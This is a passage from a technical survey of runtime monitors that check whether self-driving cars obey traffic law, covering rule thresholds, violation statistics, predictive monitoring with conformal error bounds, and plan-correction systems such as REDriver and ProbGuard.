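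The "eventually" for the car's own lane change has no time limit either. If the rule is read literally, a car that was in the left lane while another vehicle joined from the ramp ahead can never move to the right lane again without breaking it. This hardly matters in a recording of a few seconds, but it would on a long drive. A limit of several seconds would fix the problem.

### What recorded traffic showed

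Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, mostly from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| safe distance | 62.92% |
| speed limit | 77.92% |
| no unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
| not driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| not obstructing traffic by driving slowly | 99.79% |
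| no stopping; no U-turns or reversing; emergency lane in congestion | 100% each |
| all of the above | 36.56% |

The three perfect scores carry little information because no vehicle in these recordings stopped, turned or had to form an emergency lane. The access-ramp rule was left out because the recordings contain no ramps.

The result for safe distance is more informative, since more than a third of drivers failed a rather generous standard. However, the percentages don't apply to whole journeys, because each recording lasted only several seconds and a longer one gives a driver more chances to break an "always" rule. The study measured how often drivers depart from the formulas, but it didn't test whether the formulas agree with the law, since no court or panel of lawyers judged the recorded drives. It used finished recordings and left online evaluation to future work.

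### Choosing which articles apply

In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built an in-vehicle monitor for Chinese traffic law. It is mainly meant to give regulators evidence about how self-driving vehicles behave, but it can also alert the driving software to violations. The underlying regulation has 25 articles on driving motor vehicles. The researchers split these into 93 rules and implemented six representative articles.

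Each rule has the form "trigger ⇒ judgement". The trigger describes when the article applies, and the judgement states what the vehicle must then do.

| Article | Trigger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 78, speed | left lane of a two-lane motorway carriageway, no speed sign | The speed is between 100 and 120 km/h. |
| 80, distance | motorway, vehicle ahead, speed below 100 km/h | The gap is more than 50 m. |
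| 82.6, lane lines | The vehicle overlaps a lane line. | It has done so for no more than 6 s. |
| 44, lane change | The vehicle overlaps a lane line and is moving sideways across it. | It does not impede the vehicle ahead or the one behind in the target lane. |
| 38.1, traffic lights | The vehicle overlaps the stop line. | The light is not red, and if it is amber, the vehicle reached the line before the change. |
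| 38.2, left turn | The vehicle enters the path of oncoming traffic at a junction. | It does not interfere with oncoming vehicles. |

The rules form a hierarchy because some manoeuvres contain others. Overtaking consists of two lane changes, and each lane change includes a stretch of driving on a lane line. The monitor checks the simplest trigger first. If the vehicle is not touching a line, the monitor can skip the rules for lane changes and overtaking. This saves computing time and, more importantly, stops the monitor from applying an article in the wrong place, such as a ban on left turns at a junction that allows them.

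The Munich group later found another way to leave out irrelevant rules. In *Efficiently Ensuring Traffic Rule Compliance of Motion Plans by Incorporating Scenario Knowledge*, Lercher, Reisenberg and Althoff simplify the formulas for the traffic scene at hand. For example, if no vehicle is approaching from the right, a right-before-left rule holds whatever the car does, so the program removes it. They prove that the shorter formula is equivalent to the original in that scene. In their experiments, this made motion planning 5.8 to 68 times faster.

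### Thresholds from human driving

Three of the six articles contain vague terms. Yu and colleagues derived four thresholds for these terms from drone recordings of Chinese traffic, using two principles: the manoeuvre must not create a risk of collision ("No Crashes"), and it must not force another vehicle to change its behaviour ("No Changes").

| Vague term | Threshold | Recorded cases used |
|---|---|---|
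| driving on a lane line | at most 6 s | 1,753 lane changes |
| impeding the vehicle ahead | time to collision above 1.8 s | 1,015 lane changes |
| impeding the vehicle behind in the target lane | a distance that depends on the difference in speed | 767 lane changes |
| interfering with oncoming vehicles | more than 3.4 s between the arrival times at the point where the paths cross | 341 left turns |

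Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The 6-second limit was chosen because 99.04% of observed lane changes took no longer than that to cross the line, and the average was 2.8 seconds. If German drivers take about as long, a car that cuts in uses up most of the three seconds in the Munich rule before it is fully in its new lane.

For the vehicle behind, "No Changes" requires evidence that its driver reacted. Yu and colleagues looked for braking harder than 0.7 m/s², a value from a United Nations regulation on brake lights, and for unusual sideways movement within the lane. They found clear interference in 33 of the 767 cases and then fitted the required distance:

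$$d_{\min}=13.6-3.4\,\Delta v\quad\text{for }-10.7\le\Delta v\le 4$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the speed of the vehicle changing lanes minus the speed of the one behind, in m/s. The required distance is 13.6 m at equal speeds and 30.6 m if the vehicle behind is 5 m/s faster. It is fixed at 50 m if the vehicle behind is much faster and at zero if it is much slower.

The formula was fitted to the distance at the start of each lane change, but the monitor applies it throughout the manoeuvre. Suppose a car starts to cross the line 35 m ahead of a vehicle that is 5 m/s faster. The distance is sufficient at first, but if neither changes speed, it falls below the required 30.6 m after 0.9 seconds, and the monitor reports a violation in the middle of the lane change.

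### How a threshold moves the verdict

Driving on a lane line shows the effect most clearly. In a field test, the vehicle touched the line at 30 seconds and stayed on it, and the monitor reported the violation at 36 seconds. The table shows when the monitor would have reported it under other limits. The last column shows how many ordinary lane changes would exceed each limit, calculated from the distribution that Yu and colleagues fitted to their data.

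| Limit | Verdict in the field test | Ordinary lane changes over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 34 s | 12% |
| 6 s | 36 s | 1% |
| 8 s | 38 s | 0.07% |

With a shorter limit, the monitor reaches a verdict earlier but reports more ordinary lane changes as violations. The article forbids driving on the line at all, so a strict reader would put the violation at 30 seconds.

A monitor could reach its verdict earlier, with the same limit, by taking into account how the vehicle can move. If the vehicle needs at least half a second to get clear of the line, it can no longer comply after 35.5 seconds.

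Some verdicts depend on the threshold. One recorded car stayed on a line for 7.4 seconds, which breaks a 6-second limit but not an 8-second one. Another turned left with a time difference of 3.2 seconds, which would have been lawful under a limit of 3 seconds.

Yu and colleagues tested how sensitive their results are to two of the thresholds. They compared *false alarms*, in which the monitor reports harmless behaviour, with *misses*, in which it fails to report a real violation.

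| Threshold | Permitted false-alarm rate | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance to the vehicle behind | 24% | 160 | 8 |
| time difference for left turns | 6% | 9 | 42 |

The two thresholds produce opposite kinds of error. The paper argues that a monitor for government use should produce few false alarms, and the left-turn threshold fits that aim but the lane-change threshold does not. If the rate means, as usual, the share of harmless lane changes that the monitor reports, these figures imply that more than 60% of its reports in the sample were false alarms.

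The thresholds also depend on how researchers analyse the data. In an earlier version of the work, *No driver, No Regulation?*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used the same motorway recordings but derived a time-to-collision threshold of 2.3 seconds instead of 1.8, and a fixed distance of 14 m to the vehicle behind. A lane change with 2 seconds to collision is a violation under the earlier time threshold but lawful under the later one.

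### Violation rates in Chinese traffic

Yu and colleagues then ran the monitor on every suitable vehicle in their two collections of recordings. AD4CHE has 53,761 vehicle paths from about five hours of recordings on congested stretches of four motorways. SIND has 30,953 paths from about 16 hours of recordings at four junctions with traffic lights in different cities.

| Violation | Cases checked | Share in violation |
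|---|---|---|
| speed | 18,953 | 95.06% |
| following distance | 18,261 | 84.46% |
| too close to the vehicle behind when changing lanes | 3,729 | 18.88% |
| driving on a lane line | 4,181 | 4.04% |
| running a red light | 12,994 | 4.19% |
| running an amber light | 12,994 | 1.68% |
| interfering with oncoming vehicles | 5,467 | 1.85% |

The two highest violation rates come from the articles with the most exact wording. On a congested motorway, few drivers can reach the minimum speed of 100 km/h or leave a gap of 50 m. One car in the second lane from the left broke both rules by driving at 55.5 km/h with a gap of 19.7 m. The verdicts are correct under the text of the law, but they don't identify bad drivers. The earlier version of the work proposed a module to cancel violations that traffic makes unavoidable.

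The amber-light rule has a similar problem. The monitor reported one car that crossed the line 0.93 seconds after the light changed. At 50 km/h, the car would have been 13 m from the line when amber appeared. With the reaction time and braking limit from the previous section, it would have needed 26 m to stop, so it could not have avoided the violation. The coded rule omits the Vienna Convention's exception for drivers in this position.

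The rates for the vague articles are lower partly because Yu and colleagues set the thresholds and tested the monitor on the same recordings. Their sensitivity test suggests that many of the reports behind the 18.88% rate for lane changes are false alarms, although they attribute that rate to aggressive drivers.

### Tests on a real vehicle

For the field tests, the researchers installed the monitor on an industrial computer in a self-driving commercial vehicle made by FAW Jiefang. It received data from the driving software over the vehicle's internal network and sent its results back. The tests took place at a motorway test site in Shandong and covered three staged violations:

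- The vehicle approached a slower one in the same lane. The monitor reported a violation at 23.3 seconds, when the gap had shrunk to 50 m, and ended it at 32.5 seconds, when the vehicle changed lanes.
- The vehicle cut in too closely ahead of another. The monitor reported this at 34.7 seconds, during the lane change.
- The vehicle drove along a lane line, with the result described above.

The first report ends when the vehicle complies again, so this is recurrent monitoring.

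One round of computation took about 1.3 milliseconds. At 60 km/h, the vehicle moves about 2 cm in that time, so nearly all the delay before a verdict comes from the rules. The tests are good evidence that the monitor can keep pace with a moving vehicle but weak evidence of its accuracy, because the paper describes only three staged violations and no lawful drives that could have revealed false alarms.

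The monitor uses only what the vehicle has already done. The earlier version also used the driving software's decisions, so it could recognise an intended lane change. Yu and colleagues explain there that forecasts of other road users would give the earliest warnings, but the results would then depend on the forecasts. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses such forecasts to plan lawful driving.

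### Can common habits define the law?

Thresholds based on human driving may legalise common offences. If most drivers cut in too closely, a limit that most drivers meet will permit doing so.

Yu and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that driving handbooks only offer advice, which cannot establish an offence, and that safety models are usually too strict. In their data, most vehicles changing lanes kept less distance than Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a well-known model, requires, usually without incident. They also argue that drivers will not accept penalties based on a standard that most people fail to meet. Where the law gives a number, however, they apply it even if most drivers break it, as with speed, where they found a violation rate of 95%.

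"No Changes" partly answers the objection, because it depends on the effect of a manoeuvre and not on how common it is. A lane change that makes the driver behind brake counts as interference even if everyone drives that way. But the study found bold drivers who did not slow down even when a car turned left close in front of them. By this measure, a manoeuvre that would be an offence in front of a cautious driver is harmless in front of a bold one, even if it is a near miss. The objection applies more strongly to the 6-second limit, which is based almost entirely on how long drivers usually take. All the motorway data also come from congested roads, where drivers may accept smaller gaps than they would in free-flowing traffic.

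It seems best to use two sets of thresholds, as with the braking limits at a traffic light. To prove an offence, a regulator needs a limit that few careful drivers exceed. The driving software should plan with a stricter limit, so that a small error doesn't turn into a violation. Yu and colleagues accept that conservative models suit decision-making, and they want government agencies and other interested parties to help set the final values.

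### How much of the law is in machine-readable form

Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, survey the field and find that most research covers only part of the traffic code, such as motorway driving or basic traffic signals. They call it daunting to encode the full code of even one country and keep it up to date. (Their account of individual papers needs checking. They credit the Munich rules with the half-the-speedometer distance, which is not in the published formula, and Yu's monitor with emergency braking, although it only reports violations.)

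Exceptions to traffic rules are particularly difficult to handle. In one framework, a car may cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". This exception prevents an unfair verdict, but somebody then has to define "caution". Other researchers rank the rules, so that a car may break a minor one to avoid a collision. One project allows drivers to exceed the speed limit by 5%, to match how police enforce it. For a car accelerating at 1 m/s² past a limit of 100 km/h, this delays the violating verdict by 1.4 seconds.

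The survey also describes an unresolved conflict between lawful and natural driving. A car that follows every rule strictly may disrupt traffic, while one that copies human drivers will break the law. Mehdipour and colleagues had also found no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow traffic rules.

Language models may reduce the work of writing rules by hand. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and trained a model to label each with the situations it covers, using a list of 227 labels such as "T-intersection". A provision applies when all its labels match the current scene, so the labels serve the same purpose as Yu's hand-written triggers. The model found 95% of the correct labels, but about a quarter of those it assigned were wrong. A wrong label could stop a provision from applying where it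 should, and the monitor would then miss violations.

Jian and colleagues also tested an onboard monitor on 20 automated driving systems at a national competition, with virtual traffic added to real roads. According to the monitor, 85% of the systems crossed lane markings illegally and more than half failed to give way properly, for example to emergency vehicles or pedestrians. Experts confirmed its reports. The organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these figures don't show how often such systems break the law in ordinary traffic.

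## Predicted violations: warning and correcting before the verdict is certain

A monitor that reports a violation only once it is certain cannot warn while the car can still avoid it. A predictive monitor can warn earlier because it bases its verdict on a forecast of what the car and surrounding traffic will probably do, but some of its warnings are wrong.

### Certain and predicted verdicts

The car from the traffic-light example drives at 15 m/s and needs 30 m to stop. It is now 60 m from a light that will stay red, and it isn't slowing down. The formal verdict on "do not cross on red" is inconclusive, since the car has twice the distance it needs to stop. But if 85 of 100 cars that were still at full speed at this point went on to run the light, a predictive monitor could warn at 60 m.

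| | Conclusive verdict | Predicted verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | every continuation that the car could carry out | a forecast of the likely continuations |
| Earliest moment in the example | just under 30 m, about 2 s before the line | 60 m, 4 s before the line |
| Effect of later observations | They cannot reverse it. | They may reverse it, for example if the car brakes at 50 m. |
| Possible sources of error | wrong measurements, wrong braking limit | the same, and a wrong forecast |

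The confidence-scored guesses about a blocked car in the third section were predicted verdicts in this sense.

### Lead time, false alarms and missed violations

The *lead time* is the time between a warning and the violation. For a predictive monitor, a *false alarm* is a warning in a run that would have stayed lawful, and a *missed violation* is a violation with no warning before it. All three depend on the threshold at which the monitor warns, so adjusting it to improve one can also change the others.

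In an invented example, 10 of 100 cars approaching a red light run it. The monitor estimates the probability of a violation throughout each approach and warns when the estimate exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | Violations with a warning | Missed violations | False alarms in 90 lawful approaches | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 0 | 27 | 4 s |
| 60% | 8 | 2 | 9 | 2.5 s |
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 s |

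With the lowest threshold, the monitor misses no violations, but 27 of its 37 warnings are false. With the highest, five of its six warnings are correct, but they come on average one second before the car reaches the line, too late for a car travelling at 15 m/s to stop.

The proportion of correct warnings also depends on how common violations are. If only one approach in 1,000 ended in a violation, the monitor with the 60% threshold would produce about 999 false alarms for every 8 correct warnings. This matters for the simulator studies below, several of which use scenarios that researchers chose because they lead to violations.

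A long lead time is weak evidence that a monitor predicts violations well unless the false-alarm rate is also known, because a monitor that warns at the start of every drive has the longest possible lead time.

### Forecasting violations on German motorways

Driving software usually assumes that other drivers obey the law, so its forecasts of their movements fail when one of them breaks it. In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* (2021), Gressenbuch and Althoff trained neural networks to predict such violations. They used three of the Munich motorway rules, which require drivers to keep a safe distance, avoid unnecessary braking and obey the speed limit.

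Their method works as follows.

1. A program calculates the robustness of the whole rule and of its parts, such as the difference between the actual gap and the safe distance.
2. If a rule applies to all other vehicles, the program uses the vehicle with the lowest robustness.
3. It scales each value to lie between −1 and 1, using a plausible range such as 200 m for distances along the road. This reduces the problem of mixed units that affected robustness in the cruise-control study.
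4. The network receives these values for the last 1.6 seconds. For each of the next 20 samples, which cover 4 seconds, it estimates the probability that the vehicle will then be breaking the rule.

The data came from highD, a collection of drone recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues also used. Gressenbuch and Althoff trained on three fifths of the resulting scenarios and tested on one fifth. They measured accuracy by combining precision, the share of warnings that are correct, with recall, the share of violations that the network predicts.

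| Rule | Time steps in violation | Accuracy over the 4 s horizon |
|---|---|---|
| speed limit | 36.65% | highest of the three, almost constant |
| safe distance | 11.47% | declines as the horizon grows |
| no unnecessary braking | 0.02% | much lower; no useful prediction beyond about 2 s |

Speeding is easy to predict because motorway speeds change slowly. The test scores every future sample separately, so correctly predicting that a car already speeding will still be speeding in four seconds raises the score. The high score therefore shows that the network recognises persistent violations. It is weaker evidence that the network can predict when a lawful driver will start to speed, which a warning requires.

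Unnecessary braking is hard to predict because it occurs in only one of 5,000 samples, so the network has few examples to learn from, even though the researchers raised the share of violations in the training data to 40%. Also, if a driver brakes for no visible reason, there may be no earlier sign for the network to detect.

Gressenbuch and Althoff also compared their networks, which predict violations directly, with a two-step method that predicts each vehicle's path and then checks it against the rules. The predicted positions were off by an average of 0.01 m at the first step and 0.76 m at the last. The direct networks were better for safe distance and equally good for speed. For braking, they were better up to 2.4 seconds ahead but detected fewer violations beyond that. Training a direct network optimises the verdict itself, but each new rule needs new training, while a path predictor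 can serve any rule.

### Calibration runs and error bounds

There is no guaranteed limit on how often these networks are wrong. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) provides one for the two-step method. Conformal prediction measures a predictor's errors on runs it was not trained on and uses them to bound the error on the next run.

1. Train a network to predict the rest of a run from its beginning.
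2. For each of $K$ further runs, the *calibration runs*, subtract the actual robustness from the predicted robustness. A positive result means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Choose an accepted failure level $\delta$, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at position $p=\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$ as the bound $C$. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. On a new run, predict the robustness. If it is greater than $C$, the monitor clears the run.

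For example, a car has to stay within a certain distance of the lane centre, and nine calibration runs give these errors in metres:

$$-0.3,\;-0.2,\;-0.1,\;0,\;0.1,\;0.1,\;0.2,\;0.3,\;0.5$$

With $\delta$ = 20%, $p$ is 8 and $C$ is 0.3 m. The monitor clears a new run with a predicted margin of 0.4 m but not one with a margin of 0.2 m.

If the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The chance that it takes one of the first eight, and so does not exceed $C$, is at least 80%. This bound holds however poor the network is, but a poor network produces large errors and a large $C$, so the monitor clears few runs.

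### What the guarantee covers

If the monitor clears a run that then violates the requirement, the predicted robustness was above $C$ but the actual robustness was zero or less. The prediction error was therefore greater than $C$, which happens in at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs. With $\delta$ = 5%, at most 5% of *all* runs are both cleared and in violation.

The 5% is a share of all runs, not just the cleared ones. If a monitor clears 10 of 100 runs and 5 of those 10 break the requirement, the guarantee still holds, although half of the clearances were wrong. The 5% is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so an unlucky set can give a higher failure rate.

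The guarantee applies to one forecast at a moment fixed in advance. A monitor that makes 20 forecasts during a drive, each with a 5% error limit, has no useful limit for the whole drive unless it is calibrated for one. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) gives separate results for calibration at random times and over whole episodes.

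The method also does not limit false alarms. If the monitor issues a warning for every run it does not clear, a cautious bound can produce many false alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which concerns robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements, instead calibrates the alarm threshold on successful runs. This limits the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, but not the share of failures that go undetected.

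### The CARLA test

Lindemann and colleagues tested their method on two neural-network controllers that had to keep a car in its lane through a long left turn in CARLA. They added random noise to the steering and throttle commands and varied the starting position. They ran each controller 1,000 times and used 700 runs for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. With $\delta$ = 5%, the bound was the 191st smallest of the 200 calibration errors.

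The first requirement was that the car stays within 2.25 m of the lane centre after 10 seconds. The second was that whenever it is 1.25 m or more off centre, it gets back within 1.25 m in the next 5 seconds and stays there for 5 seconds. The monitor made one forecast per run, partway through the turn.

| Controller | Requirement | Runs with an error within the bound | Runs without a wrong clearance |
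|---|---|---|---|
| learned by imitation | stay within 2.25 m | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| learned by imitation | return to the centre | 98 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| with a learned safety function | stay within 2.25 m | 95 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| with a learned safety function | return to the centre | 92 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

The third column should be about 95, and 92 is within the variation expected from 100 runs. The last column overstates the monitor's performance because it counts every run the monitor did not clear as a success, whatever happened afterwards. A monitor that never cleared anything would score 100. The test is good evidence for the error bound, but it does not show how many useful warnings the monitor gave or how many were false.

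A second version instead bounds the error of each predicted position and assumes the worst position within those bounds. This shows which part of a requirement is in danger, and when. But this version divides $\delta$ among all the predicted steps, so a forecast of 200 steps with $\delta$ = 5% needs at least 3,999 calibration runs. Lindemann and colleagues had enough runs for this in a test with a simulated aircraft, but not in CARLA.

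### When conditions change

A monitor calibrated on dry roads has no guarantee in the rain. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) restore the guarantee if the difference between the two conditions can be quantified. One measure is the total variation distance $\epsilon$, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two conditions.

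If the monitor keeps its old bound, the failure level can rise from $\delta$ to $\delta+\epsilon$. To compensate, the monitor takes its bound from further up the sorted list of errors, at position

$$p=\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\epsilon)\rceil.$$

With 200 calibration runs, $\delta$ = 5% and $\epsilon$ = 2%, the bound moves from the 191st to the 195th smallest error. If $\epsilon$ is as large as $\delta$, no finite bound exists, and the monitor can't clear any run.

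That limit is easy to reach. In one of their tests, a simulated robot arm moved a box to a target position. Shifting the range of starting positions by 1 cm in two directions produced an estimated $\epsilon$ of 5.1%. The researchers still got a bound because they had set $\delta$ to 20%, but they would not have got one with the 5% used in the CARLA test.

Zhao and colleagues estimated $\epsilon$ by comparing 800 runs from each set of conditions. A developer can do the same for rain with enough recordings of drives in the rain, but not for conditions that nobody anticipated. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, engineers have to choose $\epsilon$. They did not test the method on cars.

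### REDriver: correcting the plan

A warning helps only if something acts on it. In *runtime enforcement*, a program monitors a running system and changes the system's behaviour as little as possible so that it meets a requirement. Earlier enforcement systems for cars mostly used emergency braking or restarted a faulty component. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) instead corrects the planned path.

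REDriver works with Apollo, an open-source driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's planning module repeatedly produces a list of future positions and speeds for the car, along with a forecast of other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. A separate control module turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. REDriver intercepts the plan between the two modules:

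1. It combines the plan with the forecast and calculates the robustness of the result for formulas that express Chinese traffic law.
2. If the robustness is at or below a threshold, it finds the earliest planned step at which this happens.
3. It calculates how strongly each quantity at that step affects the robustness.
4. It changes the most influential quantity that the car can control, such as its position or speed, and passes the plan on.

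In one of the paper's examples, a car approaches a light that is about to turn red. The rule requires the car to stop within 3 seconds if it is less than 2 m from the stop line when the light is red. The threshold is 10.

| Time | Planned distance to the line | Forecast light | Robustness of the plan so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 44 m | green | 42 |
| 2 s | 30.66 m | amber | 28.66 |
| 4 s | 19.17 m | amber | 17.17 |
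| 6 s | 8.15 m | amber | 6.15 |
| 8 s | 0.75 m past the line | red | 0 |

The robustness first falls below 10 at 6 seconds. REDriver moves the planned position at that step 7.7 m back, which raises the robustness at that step to 13.85.

The correction leaves the next planned position unchanged, however. If the car followed the corrected plan exactly, it would cover 16.6 m between 6 and 8 seconds, faster than before, and still end up past the line on red. Sun and colleagues treat the planner as a black box and do not model how one planned position depends on another. Apollo soon replaces the whole plan, so the correction serves more as a small adjustment than as a complete new route.

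### How well the corrections worked

The researchers tested REDriver in the LGSVL driving simulator, in scenarios designed to make Apollo break the law. They ran each scenario 100 times without REDriver and 100 times with it at each threshold. The percentage in the table is the share of plans that REDriver changed.

| Threshold | Double-lined junction: lawful runs | Single-direction junction: lawful runs | T-junction: lawful runs |
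|---|---|---|---|
| without REDriver | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| 0 | 73 (5%) | 26 (3%) | 41 (9%) |
| 0.7 | 99 (6%) | 95 (3%) | 50 (8%) |
| 1.2 | 81 (17%) | 24 (41%) | 39 (52%) |

With a threshold of 0, REDriver acts only when the plan already breaks the rule, which is often too late. At 1.0 or above, it changes many lawful plans, and the corrections themselves cause problems. The researchers found the best threshold, 0.7, by trying different values on the same scenarios, and they do not show that it would work elsewhere.

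At the T-junction REDriver achieved little. Traffic there was heavy, and Apollo's own stop commands take priority over the plan.

At the other two junctions, Apollo had broken the rules mainly by hesitating at a green light, and the large gains came from REDriver making it drive on. These results are strong evidence that small changes to a plan can make a car more law-abiding, but we can infer little from them about whether REDriver would keep a car from running a red light. Checking and correcting a plan took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12. The method assumes accurate sensor data.

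### Filtering many plans

REDriver corrects the one plan that Apollo has already chosen. Many planners first generate a large set of candidate plans, and *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) proposes checking these candidates before the planner chooses one.

Each rule has one part about what has happened so far and another about what should happen next. For the rule "if another car has just cut in, restore the safe gap within 3 seconds", the monitor checks the first part against the actual drive. If a car has cut in, it checks the second part against every candidate trajectory, rejecting one that holds the current speed and keeping one that slows down in time.

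To check the second part, the program starts at the last predicted state and works back to the present. This turns a rule about the future into a rule about the past, for which fast monitors already exist. Speed matters because, as Ulus points out, a modern planner may generate thousands of candidates, each up to 30 seconds long with hundreds of states. At 100 nanoseconds per state, which is within the range Ulus reports for the underlying software, checking one formula on 1,000 candidates with 300 states each takes 30 milliseconds.

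Ulus distinguishes rejecting a candidate plan from reaching an early verdict. After a rejection, the car would break the rule only if it followed that plan and the forecast was right. The paper describes the logic and the software design but reports no driving experiment, and it does not discuss what the car should do if the program rejects every candidate.

### ProbGuard: the probability of a violation

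A single planned path also does not show how likely a violation is. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, estimate this probability from earlier runs. They designed the monitor mainly for language-model agents, but it needs only a sequence of observed states, so they also tested it on Apollo.

ProbGuard describes each moment of a drive by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the light is red and whether the car has stopped. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often one state followed another in the recorded runs and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, the kind of model that Fischer's method also assumes. For rules with a deadline, the state also includes a countdown.

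Suppose the car was in the state "moving, close to the junction" at 100 recorded steps. After 60 of them it was still in that state, after 30 it had passed the junction lawfully, and after 10 it had broken the rule. The probability $x$ of an eventual violation from this state satisfies

$$x=0.1+0.6\,x,$$

so $x$ is 25% and the probability of remaining lawful is 75%. ProbGuard raises an alarm when the second number falls below a threshold $\theta$, so a *higher* $\theta$ means more alarms.

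In a left-turn scenario, for example, the estimated collision risk for a slow car was 47.15% if no vehicle with priority was ahead and 56.78% if there was one, so the probabilities of staying safe were about 53% and 43%. With $\theta$ = 0.3 neither state triggers an alarm, with 0.5 only the second does, and with 0.7 both do.

### Long warnings and false alarms

The driving test used seven simulated scenarios that end in a violation. Wang and colleagues learned a separate chain for each scenario from 30 runs, measured the lead time, and compared it with REDriver's. They measured false alarms on other runs that stayed lawful. The table includes REDriver's results only at its highest threshold, which gave its longest warnings.

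| Requirement | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | REDriver, threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop for amber | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| stop for red, scenario 2 | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 3.30 s |
| no collision, scenario 3 | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s | 0.77 s |
| stop for red, scenario 4 | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s | 3.53 s |
| stop for red, scenario 5 | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s | 8.04 s |
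| no collision, scenario 6 | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s | 1.71 s |
| stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| **False-alarm rate** | 0% | 75% | 100% | not measured |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that also raised an alarm in every lawful run. Only the $\theta$ = 0.3 column describes a usable monitor. Four of its warnings came more than 6 seconds before the violation, and three came less than a second before. One calculation takes about 0.1 seconds, so the 0.01-second warning would arrive after the violation. If the monitor runs only once or twice a second, as Wang and colleagues suggest, the other two short warnings could also come too late.

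Some of the long warnings are also less impressive than they look. Under the amber rule, the car has 10 seconds to stop, so an alarm 15.84 seconds before the violation came almost 6 seconds before the rule applied. The monitor had learned its probabilities from runs of the same scenario, so it may have been responding to the scenario rather than to anything the car was doing wrong. In the traffic jam, the car has 20 seconds to stop, and the alarm came only when that time had almost run out.

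At $\theta$ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver in two scenarios, at the same time in two and later in three. We can't tell which is better without REDriver's false-alarm rate, though Sun and colleagues found that REDriver changed up to half of all plans at this threshold.

Thirty runs is also a small sample. Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to estimate the probability to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. They present the test as a check of whether the monitor is useful with little data. Even with more runs, the estimate would still depend on the yes-or-no questions. If the questions don't cover whether the car is already braking, the chain assigns the same risk to a braking car and an accelerating one.

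### What would have happened otherwise?

Suppose a monitor warns that a car will run a red light, the software brakes, and the car stops at the line. The run alone does not show whether the monitor prevented a violation or gave a false alarm because the car would have stopped anyway.

The studies deal with this in different ways:

| Study | After a warning | What the researchers measured | What remains unknown |
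|---|---|---|---|
| Gressenbuch and Althoff | Recorded traffic continues. | correct and missed predictions | whether a warning would have helped |
| Lindemann and colleagues | The simulation continues. | prediction errors and wrong clearances | the same |
| Wang and colleagues, driving test | The simulation continues. | lead time in violating runs, false alarms in lawful runs | the same |
| Sun and colleagues | REDriver changes the plan. | lawful runs with and without REDriver | which corrections were necessary |
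| Cluitmans | The car brakes. | share of runs with an alarm, share with a violation | which alarms were false |

The first three do not intervene in the run, so its outcome shows whether each prediction was right, but it cannot show whether the car could have used the warning. Sun and colleagues measured this, but only on average. At the single-direction junction, REDriver with a threshold of 0.7 raised the number of lawful runs from 18 to 95. It changed about 12 plans per run, and the comparison cannot show how many of those changes made a difference.

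In the bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) studies a monitor that has to predict whether a simulated car will hit a parked one. The car brakes at every alarm, which makes it impossible to count false alarms. Cluitmans therefore reports the *alarm rate*, the share of runs with an alarm, and the *violation rate*, the share with a collision. The violation rate usefully includes collisions in which the alarm was correct but came too late for the car to brake in time. In the simplest scenario, few runs ended in a collision and the alarm rate was stable. In more complex scenarios, the alarm rate was much higher than the violation rate.

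Runs without the monitor make these two rates more informative. If 20% of runs end in a collision without the monitor, and the monitor raises an alarm in 60% of runs, at least 40% of runs must have had a false alarm, although these figures don't show which ones.

A simulator allows a more direct test. Researchers could save the situation when the alarm occurs and run it forward many times, with and without the correction. If 80 of 100 uncorrected runs break the rule, the alarm was well founded. A single run would not be enough because identical scenarios can turn out differently, which is why Sun and colleagues repeated each scenario 100 times.

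Corrections also affect the predictor. Lindemann and colleagues calibrated theirs on runs without intervention, and the behaviour of a car that brakes at every warning no longer matches those runs. This is the kind of change that Zhao and colleagues describe, so engineers have to recalibrate the monitor with the corrections switched on.

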